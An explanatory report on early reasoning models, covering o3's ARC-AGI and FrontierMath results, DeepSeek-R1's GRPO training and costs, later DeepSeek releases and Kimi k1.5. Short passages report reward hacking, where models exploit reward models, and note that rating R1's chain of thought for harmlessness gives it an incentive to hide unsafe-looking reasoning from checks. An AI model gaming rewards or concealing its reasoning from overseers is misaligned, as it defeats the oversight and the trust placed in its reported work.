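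He had also said repeatedly before the o3 result that passing his test would not amount to AGI, so he did not change his standard in response to it. He called o3 "a big milestone on the way towards AGI" in a post on X, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’* (Goldman, 2024). His endorsement carries weight because he designed the test to expose what language models lacked. But he also had some interest in promoting the result, since it brought attention to ARC Prize, which planned to work with OpenAI on future tests.

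OpenAI did not claim to have achieved AGI at the announcement. Willison noted that nobody on the livestream used the term except in the name of the test.

Others did claim that o3 was AGI when OpenAI released it in April. In Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen wrote, "I think it is AGI, seriously." He suggested that readers ask o3 many questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He dismissed benchmarks and said he knew AGI when he saw it. He expected little immediate effect on society, because people would take a long time to learn to use it properly. He also expected securities prices to move little, because investors had already priced in rapid progress in AI.

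Cowen wrote in a follow-up, quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast range of topics. He conceded that it made mistakes and that simple questions could trick it, and he did not mind if others preferred not to call it AGI.

Cowen's informal test covers more subjects than any benchmark, and o3's breadth of knowledge was remarkable. But the result depends on what the questioner expected, so two people could see the same answers and reach opposite conclusions. The test also doesn't show abilities that stricter definitions require, such as the high autonomy in OpenAI's charter or the learning of new skills in Google DeepMind's levels.

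The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, called the argument "half-assed" in *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy* (2025) and complained that Cowen rarely mentioned prominent sceptics. The business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), was unsure whether o3 was AGI but thought it could credibly count as "Jagged AGI", superhuman in some areas and unreliable in others.

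### How the result aged

The o3 that OpenAI released to the public was a different model from the one that had made headlines in December. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), published six days after the release, reports that OpenAI confirmed this. The released model could process images, was tuned for chat and other products, and had less computing power available for each answer. ARC Prize now calls the December version o3-preview.

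The released model scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at its low setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize refused to treat this as a score because answers to the easier puzzles tended to come back first. It later obtained a full result of 60.8%, which justified its caution.

The table combines that result with others from ARC Prize's mid-2025 comparison, *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*. Claude Opus 4 is made by Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

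| System | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per puzzle | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | $200 | – | – |
| o3 (high) | 60.8% | $0.50 | 6.5% | $0.83 |
| o3-pro (high) | 59.3% | $4.16 | 4.9% | $7.55 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.7% | $1.25 | 8.6% | $1.93 |

Within six months, a product had come within 15 points of o3-preview at one four-hundredth of the listed cost. By ARC Prize's later estimate of $26 for o3-preview, the product still cost only about one-fiftieth as much.

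ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It kept the grid format, but its puzzles combine several rules or give symbols a meaning that the solver has to infer. The released o3 scored 2.9% at its medium setting and 6.5% at high, far below the 30% that Chollet had suggested as a ceiling for the preview. The differences among the leading systems mean little at this level, since Claude Opus 4's lead over o3 amounts to two or three puzzles in a set of 120.

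A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, called the result "conclusive disconfirmation" of Cowen's claim. It also argued that a human-level score would not be evidence of AGI. These positions are compatible if the ability to solve the puzzles is necessary for general intelligence but not sufficient. Cowen could reply that his standard never included such puzzles. The result counts heavily against o3 under Chollet's definition and much less under Cowen's.

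In mid-2025, ARC Prize said that the uniformly poor scores strongly suggested that all the leading reasoning systems shared limitations, and that AGI still needed new ideas. But in July 2026, sixteen months after ARC-AGI-2 launched, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on it.

Either the limitations that ARC Prize had identified were therefore less fundamental than they seemed, or developers found ways around them. Outsiders can't easily tell which, since OpenAI does not publish its full training methods. Either way, a very low score on a new test is a poor guide to how long the test will stay difficult. ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-2 to challenge the reasoning systems of its day, so their low initial scores were unsurprising.

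The high score is hard to interpret too. A program can check the answer to a grid puzzle, so these puzzles are well suited to RL with verifiable rewards. Once a format is public, a developer can also generate many similar puzzles for practice. A model trained this way may solve new puzzles of the same kind without becoming much better at learning unfamiliar tasks. Success on ARC-AGI-2 does show that later models overcame a weakness that o3 had, and they are unlikely to have simply memorised the answers, because the puzzles are semi-private. Finding out whether the models also improved at other kinds of task requires a test in another format, which ARC Prize set out to build with ARC-AGI-3.

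### The FrontierMath dispute

In December, OpenAI also reported o3's score on FrontierMath, a set of original problems by expert mathematicians that the research institute Epoch AI had introduced the month before. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Earlier models had solved about 2% of the problems, and OpenAI said that o3 solved 25%.

OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, but Epoch AI did not disclose this when it introduced the benchmark. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and has access to their solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would withhold. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch first acknowledged OpenAI's support on December 20 and explained the ownership and access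 only later.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about the arrangement. In the comments on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. The economist Paul Romer wrote in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI had "secretly paid" for the benchmark and received privileged access in return.

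There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it without an independent test. Several commenters pointed out that a company can benefit from a test without training on it. If the company tests many versions of a model on the same problems and keeps the best ones, the final score will tend to overstate the model's ability on new problems.

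Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025, and Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that it scored about 10%. Epoch says in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that it had no part in OpenAI's own test, and it lists possible reasons why the two results differed. OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more computing power, or an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290.

The different problems can hardly explain the gap by themselves. A score of 10% on 290 problems means about 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 had been among OpenAI's 180 problems, the released model would have scored only 16% on that set. The different model and the amount of computing power probably account for much of the rest. OpenAI's chart had shown two values for o3, a dark bar at about 7% and a lighter one at 25%, without explaining the difference. If the dark bar was for a single attempt, Epoch's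 10% agrees with it fairly well, and the misleading part was the headline figure of 25%.

Released models reached that level later in 2025. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), published that October, gives 29% as the best score in a single run, achieved by OpenAI's GPT-5. Repeated attempts again raised the share of problems solved substantially, with GPT-5 solving 46% at least once in 32 runs.

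Epoch originally estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A faulty answer key usually makes a correct solution count as wrong, so the errors are more likely to have lowered the early scores, including both of o3's, than to have raised them.

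## DeepSeek-R1: the training method published

DeepSeek, a Chinese company affiliated with a hedge fund, released R1 on January 20, 2025, a month after OpenAI announced o3. R1 did about as well as o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek let anyone download R1's parameters, showed users its chain of thought and explained its training method, all of which OpenAI had kept private for o1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training method, and DeepSeek later expanded the paper with details of its data and costs. In September 2025 the journal Nature published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

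The paper covers two models, R1-Zero and R1. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to reason using only reinforcement learning, starting from a base model. It solved problems well, but its reasoning was hard to read, so DeepSeek made R1, which also learned from written examples.

### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning on a base model

Both models started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture of experts, which is a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token, or piece of text. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek had trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Developers normally fine-tune a base model on worked examples before RL. Guo and colleagues skipped this step for R1-Zero because they suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover. Written solutions often leave out the checking and rethinking that led to them.

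A short instruction before each question told the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of markers and its answer inside another, but gave no guidance on how to reason. A program then added two equally weighted rewards. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer matched the known one or, for programming problems, whether the code passed a set of tests. The format reward depended on whether the model had used the markers.

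DeepSeek did not use a reward model, a second network trained to rate answers, for these problems. It had found that during large-scale RL, the model being trained learns to exploit flaws in the reward model to get high ratings without doing the task well, which is called reward hacking. For the same reason, DeepSeek rejected reward models that rate each step of the reasoning.

During training, R1-Zero's pass@1 score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, slightly above the 74.4% OpenAI had first reported for o1. With a vote among 16 attempts, it reached 86.7%. On MATH, R1-Zero soon solved over 90% of the easier problems, while its accuracy on the hardest of the five levels rose from about 55% to 90%.

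Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain much of this rise. The AIME questions were public before the base model's knowledge cutoff in July 2024, and DeepSeek concedes that its filter for removing test questions from the training data could miss paraphrases. But the base model had the same exposure and scored only 15.6%. The mathematics problems used for RL came from competitions held before 2023. DeepSeek also tested R1-Zero on a Chinese mathematics olympiad held after the cutoff, where it scored 88.1%, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's standard chat model built on the same base.

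### How GRPO works

DeepSeek used an RL method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which judges each answer against other answers to the same question. One round of training has four steps:

1. The current model writes a group of answers to a question. DeepSeek used groups of 16.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, r.
3. The training software computes each answer's advantage, A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.
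4. The software adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, within limits.

Suppose a model writes eight answers and two are right. Each right answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0. If all eight follow the format, the format reward is the same for each and cancels out. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. A right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and a wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

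If six of the eight are right, each right answer gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. In a group of 16, a single right answer gets +3.87. The method thus gives most weight to rare successes on hard questions and rare failures on easy ones.

If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the group, so the choice of questions is important. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt, about 15% of groups of 16 answers will contain at least one right answer. If the chance is 0.1%, fewer than 2% will. This kind of RL therefore needs a base model that already succeeds occasionally. DeepSeek concluded that base models have substantial untapped potential for reasoning, though researchers still dispute whether RL adds new ability or only makes existing ability more reliable.

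The limits in the fourth step keep the model from changing too fast. For each answer, let ρ be the probability that the updated model would write it, divided by the probability under the version that did write it. The software tries to maximise

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − βD

averaged over the group. The clip function replaces ρ with the nearest value between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, making a right answer more likely improves the total only until ρ reaches 1.2, and making a wrong answer less likely helps only until ρ falls to 0.8. Beyond those points the software has no reason to push further on the evidence of this batch.

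In R1's first RL stage, DeepSeek set ε to 10, which is very loose. The upper limit then applies only when a good answer has become 11 times as likely, and the lower limit never applies because ρ can't be negative. DeepSeek found that lower values discarded the updates for too many tokens, while higher ones could make training unstable.

The last term, βD, penalizes the updated model for drifting from a reference model. If q is the reference model's probability of writing the answer divided by the updated model's, then D = q − log q − 1, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. DeepSeek set β to only 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model changed more than how far it changed in total.

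An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), requires a second network to estimate the final reward from a partly written answer. That network is usually about as large as the model itself, and estimating the reward is especially hard when the model may later retract its early reasoning. GRPO uses the group's average instead. *DeepSeek-R1* compares the two methods on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse at a common default setting but nearly matched GRPO after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage was therefore that it needed less computing power and was simpler to run.

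For R1-Zero, DeepSeek repeated the process for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each. That comes to about 5.3 million answers.

### Longer answers and the "aha moment"

R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, although no reward depended on length. Longer reasoning more often led to right answers, so the training made it more common. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. The old limit had apparently been constraining the model, so DeepSeek's choices also affected how the answers grew, although DeepSeek attributes the growth entirely to the model's own adaptation.

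The best-known passage in the paper shows an intermediate version of R1-Zero working on the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. After several lines of algebra, the model writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and goes back to the original equation to redo the steps. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment" for its researchers too, and took it as a sign that RL can lead a model to develop advanced strategies that nobody taught it.

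DeepSeek supports the anecdote with word counts. The model almost never used the word "wait" early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it much more often after step 8,000. Three people also listed ten words associated with reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check". The model's use of these words rose five- to sevenfold.

The counts show that the model's writing changed, but not that its rethinking corrected errors. Longer answers contain more of every word, and the rise in "wait" came at about the same time as the new length limit. In the published passage, the second attempt begins by squaring both sides, as the first did, and the excerpt ends before the model reaches an answer. The habit of rethinking may not have been new either, since DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model was trained on a great deal of step-by-step reasoning from the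 web, including answers written by OpenAI's models. Other researchers have since challenged the "aha moment" on similar grounds.

R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. The base model was trained mainly on text in those two languages, and the rewards depended only on the answer and the markers, not on whether a human could easily read the reasoning.

### From R1-Zero to R1

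DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages. It first collected thousands of problems and had R1-Zero write several solutions to each. DeepSeek kept the solutions that were correct and readable. Annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model on these examples, which it calls cold-start data.

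The examples use the first person because DeepSeek believed users would find this more engaging. R1 tends to write "I", whereas R1-Zero usually wrote "we" or avoided pronouns. DeepSeek warns that this style may lead people to trust the model too much, and that it mostly reflects the company's design rather than human-like intelligence.

The second stage was RL with GRPO, much as for R1-Zero. To stop the model from mixing languages, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. In a separate experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but slightly lowered programming scores.

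In the third stage, the model from the second stage wrote several solutions to each problem in a large set. DeepSeek discarded the wrong and unreadable ones, leaving about 600,000 examples, and added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing, translation and factual questions. It then fine-tuned the original base model on all 800,000, so the RL in the second stage influenced the final model only through the examples it had helped to produce.

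The last stage was another 1,700 steps of RL on a mixture of tasks. As before, a program checked the answers to reasoning problems. For general requests, DeepSeek used reward models that rated helpfulness and harmlessness, but only during the final 400 steps. Using them for longer risked reward hacking, and *DeepSeek-R1* includes an example in which the helpfulness score kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell.

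DeepSeek's harmlessness rating covered R1's whole response, including the chain of thought. OpenAI had avoided this kind of training for o1 so that it could check the model's unaltered reasoning. Anyone can read R1's reasoning, but the training gave the model an incentive to keep unsafe-looking material out of it, so the reasoning may be less useful for such checks.

The table shows the scores at each of the four stages, using figures from Guo and colleagues. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about format. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a version of GPT-4 rates the model's replies above those of another model.

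| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

After the first stage, the model followed instructions far better than R1-Zero but scored 19 points lower on the AIME. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small number of cold-start examples. Later RL recovered most of the loss. The finished R1 was much more useful than R1-Zero, but it still scored lower on GPQA Diamond and the Chinese olympiad mentioned above.

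R1's jump on AlpacaEval in the last stage may partly reflect training that favored answers automated judges rate highly. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on comparisons made by DeepSeek-V3, using the prompt format of Arena-Hard, a similar test that also uses a model as the judge. Human votes suggest that this training bias doesn't explain the whole improvement. On January 24, 2025, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous replies.

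### How R1 compared with o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with its V3 and with the December 2024 version of o1. Aider-Polyglot tests code editing in several programming languages, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions about obscure subjects.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | 90.2% | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
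| Codeforces rating | 1,134 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 49.6% | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA | 24.9% | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 matched o1 on competition mathematics and programming contests but was behind on science questions, code editing and factual recall. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had difficulty accessing o1 from mainland China. The two companies may have used different prompts and settings, so small differences between the scores mean little.

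Compared with V3, R1 improved most on problems like those it was rewarded for solving in training. Its gain was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems, where it solved 49.2% and V3 solved 42.0%. DeepSeek says it trained R1 on relatively few software tasks because they take a long time to check, which slows RL down. R1 also could not use tools such as a search engine or calculator, sometimes reasoned too long about easy questions, and did worse when a prompt included worked examples.

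Outside researchers found R1 useful. Gibney (2025), in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, reports its results on ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific tasks such as analysing and visualising data. R1 was not the most accurate model, but it offered one of the best balances between ability and cost.

R1 also bears on the dispute over whether o3 searched through many possible chains of thought. R1 reaches o1's level in mathematics by writing a single chain of thought, which it makes longer for harder problems. This makes it more plausible that o3 also worked without such a search, though it doesn't show what OpenAI did.

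DeepSeek did not claim that R1 was AGI, but it predicted that machines trained in this way would surpass people at any task for which a verifier can reliably judge the result, however hard people find the task. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1's RL problems because it could not easily tell whether they were correct, and it says that nobody has yet found a reliable way to scale up this kind of RL for tasks such as writing. The prediction therefore leaves out a large part of what a system would have to do to meet a definition of AGI that covers most human work.

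### Smaller models trained on R1's reasoning

DeepSeek used the same 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller open-weight models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. They ranged from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. According to Guo and colleagues, the distilled models reasoned better than the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

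The examples average about 5,400 tokens each, so the whole set contains roughly 4.3 billion tokens, about 0.03% of the text used to train DeepSeek-V3-Base. A developer with a strong reasoning model's chains of thought can therefore pass on some of its ability to another model with relatively little text. This helps explain why OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding o1's reasoning.

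### What the $294,000 paid for

DeepSeek puts the cost of training R1 at $294,000. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the figure covers 147,000 hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips, at an assumed rent of $2 per hour:

| Work | Chip hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The $294,000 total excludes the cost of training the base model, which this training required. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, gives that cost as an estimated $5.576 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs. The total also leaves out DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a smaller model and, because it covers only chip time, the salaries of researchers and annotators.

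The two figures total about $5.9 million. Taboga compares DeepSeek's costs with Stanford AI Index estimates of $79 million in computing costs for GPT-4 and $170 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model. The comparison is rough, because DeepSeek reported its own costs and later analyses questioned them. By DeepSeek's figures, the reasoning training cost only about 5% as much as the base model, so any company that already had a good base model could afford it and follow DeepSeek's published instructions. Gibney reports that researchers, including Tunstall, who told her that R1 had "kick-started a revolution", went on to apply the methods to other models and to subjects beyond mathematics and programming.

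### The market reaction

R1 was also very cheap to use. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1-preview. Share prices barely moved at first but fell sharply a week after the release, once outside analyses and figures on R1's adoption had circulated. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost 17% of its value on Monday, January 27.

Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compares this with the reaction to Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026. Like R1, K3 came from a Chinese company and was close to the leading American models in ability. The table shows price changes over January 24–27, 2025 for R1 and July 15–17, 2026 for K3.

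| Share or index | After R1 | After K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| SOX (semiconductor companies) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI company) | – | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI company) | – | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by nearly the same amount each time, but different companies suffered most. Taboga argues that R1 changed investors' expectations about the cost of producing AI. If a company could train and run a leading model so cheaply, the industry might need far fewer chips than analysts had assumed. K3 was no such surprise, since Moonshot AI charged $15 per million output tokens, in the same range as other leading models. It mainly threatened companies that sold similar models and had few other businesses. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop AI models but have many other sources of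 income, barely moved.

Taboga does not claim that the two models caused all of these changes. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing semiconductor shares and reacting to renewed conflict between the United States and Iran. MiniMax and Zhipu have no figures for January 2025, so nobody can say how R1 would have affected them.

Taboga finds that demand for AI chips did not decline over the next 18 months, despite fears that cheap models would reduce it, and that people used both open-weight and closed models more. Lower prices seem to have led customers to use more AI rather than spend less on it. Reasoning models probably added to the demand for chips, since they write thousands of tokens before they answer. The fall in Nvidia's share price thus reflected a mistaken forecast about chips and is little evidence of how close R1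 was to AGI.

### What V3.2 and V4 kept

DeepSeek released V3.2 on December 1, 2025, and described it as a "reasoning-first" model built for agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps (DeepSeek, 2025). It also released V3.2-Speciale, a version for harder reasoning, which it said had reached gold-medal level in the 2025 international olympiads in mathematics and informatics. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2*, covers scaling up GRPO and reasoning during tool use, which R1 could not do. According to a Korean blogger's summary, *(모델 요약) DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek combined reasoning, agent and alignment tasks in one large round of RL and corrected a bias in GRPO's estimate of drift from the reference model.

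The method is still recognisable in V4. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a preview of two models, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek first trains a separate expert model for each of several areas, including mathematics, programming, agent tasks and instruction following. Each expert learns from high-quality examples and then goes through RL with GRPO, the same order as in the first two stages of R1. Reward models "tailored to specific success criteria" guide the RL. These may still include program-checked rewards, because DeepSeek also used the term "reward model" for the rule-based checks in R1.

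DeepSeek then combines the experts through on-policy distillation. The smaller R1 models learned by imitating finished solutions. In V4, the student model writes its own text, and training moves its probabilities for each next token closer to the expert's. Training minimises the reverse KL divergence, which is the sum of p(student) · log[p(student) / p(expert)] over the possible tokens. This sum is large when the student assigns a high probability to a token that the expert assigns a low one. Because the student learns from its own attempts, it gets corrections for the mistakes it tends to make, which might never appear in an expert's solutions.

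Long reasoning also influenced V4's architecture. A standard language model relates every token to every other, so the computing power this takes grows with the square of the text's length, and very long chains of thought need a great deal of it. DeepSeek redesigned the part of the network that relates tokens to handle texts of up to a million tokens. At that length, the larger V4 model needs 27% as much computing power per token as V3.2 and 10% as much memory to store earlier text.

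DeepSeek says V4 reasons slightly less well than GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and puts the gap at three to six months. V4 is still unusually good evidence that later systems build on the early reasoning models, because DeepSeek has published the training method, cites the R1 paper as the source for GRPO, and now applies GRPO to agent tasks as well as to problems with a single right answer.

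## Kimi k1.5 to Kimi K3: long reasoning, then reasoning with tools

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi assistant, published a reasoning model called Kimi k1.5 on January 20, 2025, the same day DeepSeek published R1. morluto, a blogger who wrote about k1.5's training, calls it a lesser-known model that R1 largely overshadowed. Moonshot did not release k1.5's parameters, which probably contributed to this. But the two companies used similar methods, and k1.5, unlike R1, could reason about images.

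*Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025) addresses a shortage of text for ordinary pretraining, which can only use what people have already written. A model in RL generates its own training material, and Moonshot expected this to work best if the model could write very long attempts.

### Search inside the chain of thought

Conventional planning programs search a tree of possible steps, and Tree of Thoughts applies the same idea to a language model. A system like this needs software to keep track of the tree and a critic to evaluate the branches.

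The Kimi Team pointed out that everything in such a tree can be text, including proposed steps and verdicts on them, such as "this gives a negative length, so go back". A model that can see all its earlier writing can therefore keep the history of a search in one long chain of thought and use it to decide what to try next. The length of the context then limits the search, much as the number of branches a planner can explore limits an ordinary search. If RL can teach a model to use its context well, developers don't have to build a separate search tree.

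Moonshot accordingly left out Monte Carlo tree search (the method AlphaZero uses to explore moves), reward models that rate individual steps, and the value network, the second network that PPO uses to estimate the final reward. Moonshot objected to even a perfect value network. If a model halfway through a problem could take either a correct step or a mistaken one, the network would rate the mistaken step lower, and training would discourage it. But a model that makes the mistake, notices it and recovers has produced a useful example of trial and error. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the whole attempt gets full credit.

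The update rule is close to GRPO, except that it does not divide by the standard deviation after subtracting the group's average reward. If two of eight attempts are right, a right one gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25, where GRPO would give +1.73 and −0.58. If only one of 16 is right, that attempt gets +0.94, compared with +3.87 under GRPO. Moonshot's rule thus gives less extra weight to rare successes on hard problems. Moonshot partly makes up for this by sampling problems in proportion to 1 − s, where s is the model's success rate on the problem, so harder problems come up more often.

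Moonshot extended the context for RL to 128,000 tokens and reports that accuracy kept improving as the answers grew longer. A smaller model eventually came close to a larger one's accuracy by writing longer chains of thought, although the larger one used its tokens more efficiently. These results fit the idea that longer reasoning can substitute for search, but they don't isolate the effect of length, because the training also changed the model in other ways. Part of the gain could come from better reasoning at every length.

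### How to train on very long answers

If most answers in a round of RL take 5,000 tokens and a few take 100,000, most of the chips finish early and sit idle until the longest answers are done.

Moonshot's solution, partial rollouts, limits how much of an answer the model can write in one round. If the limit is 16,000 tokens and an answer needs 50,000, the software saves the first 16,000, and the model continues from the saved text in the next round and finishes in the fourth. Shorter answers finish and contribute to training in the meantime. The software can leave the earlier parts of a long answer out of the update, which matters because older versions of the model wrote them. It also detects answers that have begun to repeat themselves, stops them early and penalises them.

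A reward based only on the final answer also rewards guessing, so Moonshot excluded multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions. It also had a model guess the answer to each remaining problem without any reasoning, and discarded the problem if any of eight guesses was right.

Even a math problem with one correct answer can be hard to grade automatically. A program that compares text would reject (a + 2)(a − 2) if the answer key has a² − 4. Moonshot therefore trained reward models to judge whether an answer matches the key. In manual checks, a model that output only a judgment was about 84.4% accurate, while one that wrote a chain of thought first was about 98.5% accurate. DeepSeek had avoided reward models for such problems because of reward hacking. Moonshot's models leave less to exploit than most reward models because they only compare an answer with a key instead of rating its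 quality.

### A reward for brevity

k1.5's answers became much longer during RL, as R1-Zero's did. DeepSeek treated this as a sign of progress. Moonshot thought that some of it was overthinking, which costs money and makes users wait, so it added a reward for length.

The software first finds the shortest and longest of the model's answers to the same problem. For each answer, it computes

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

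which runs from +0.5 for the shortest answer to −0.5 for the longest. A right answer gets λ as its length reward. A wrong answer gets λ only if it is negative, and otherwise gets 0. If all the answers have the same length, the length reward is 0 for all of them.

Take five answers of between 2,000 and 10,000 tokens:

| Length | Result | λ | Length reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Right | +0.50 | +0.50 |
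| 3,000 | Wrong | +0.375 | 0 |
| 4,000 | Right | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 8,000 | Wrong | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 10,000 | Right | −0.50 | −0.50 |

A short wrong answer gets no reward for being short, so the model can't gain by giving up quickly. The software multiplies the length reward by a weight and adds it to the reward of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. With any weight below 2, even the longest right answer scores higher than every wrong one. Moonshot found that the length penalty could slow learning at the start, so it first trained the model without the penalty.

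Moonshot also used its long-reasoning model to improve a model that gives short answers, an approach it calls long2short. It tried four methods:

- averaging the parameters of the long and short models
- having the model answer each question eight times and fine-tuning on the shortest right answer
- training on pairs of answers, with the shortest right answer as the preferred one and longer answers, right or wrong, as the rejected ones
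- running a second phase of RL with the length penalty and a much lower limit on length

Reinforcement learning used tokens most efficiently. The resulting model scored 60.8% on the AIME with an average of 3,272 tokens per answer, compared with 77.5% for the full k1.5 and 9.3% for GPT-4o. The model therefore kept much of its gain from long reasoning even when it had to be brief, which would be surprising if the gain came only from spending more time on each answer.

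### What k1.5 achieved

The Kimi Team compared k1.5 with o1 on text and image benchmarks. These included LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems; MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about charts and diagrams; and MMMU, a set of university-level questions from many subjects that include images.

| Test | o1 | k1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 74.4% | 77.5% |
| MATH-500 | 94.8% | 96.2% |
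| Codeforces (percentile) | 94 | 94 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.2% | 62.5% |
| MathVista | 71.0% | 74.9% |
| MMMU | 77.3% | 70.0% |

Moonshot's claim that k1.5 matched o1 is fair for competition mathematics. Its lead on the AIME is less than half a problem on a 15-problem paper, and it has no lead over the December version of o1, for which DeepSeek lists 79.2%. k1.5 did better than o1 on mathematical questions about images but was 7 points behind on the broader set of image questions, so its gains carried over from text to images more clearly than from mathematics to other subjects. Apart from DeepSeek's figure, all of these scores come from Moonshot, which did not release the model's parameters, so outsiders could test it only through the company's own service.

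### From answering to acting

Without tools, a model has to rely on what it learned in training and what it can work out from that. Tools let it check both through actions offered by the software around it, such as searching the web or running a program. When the model writes a request for an action, the software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. A task may take many such rounds.

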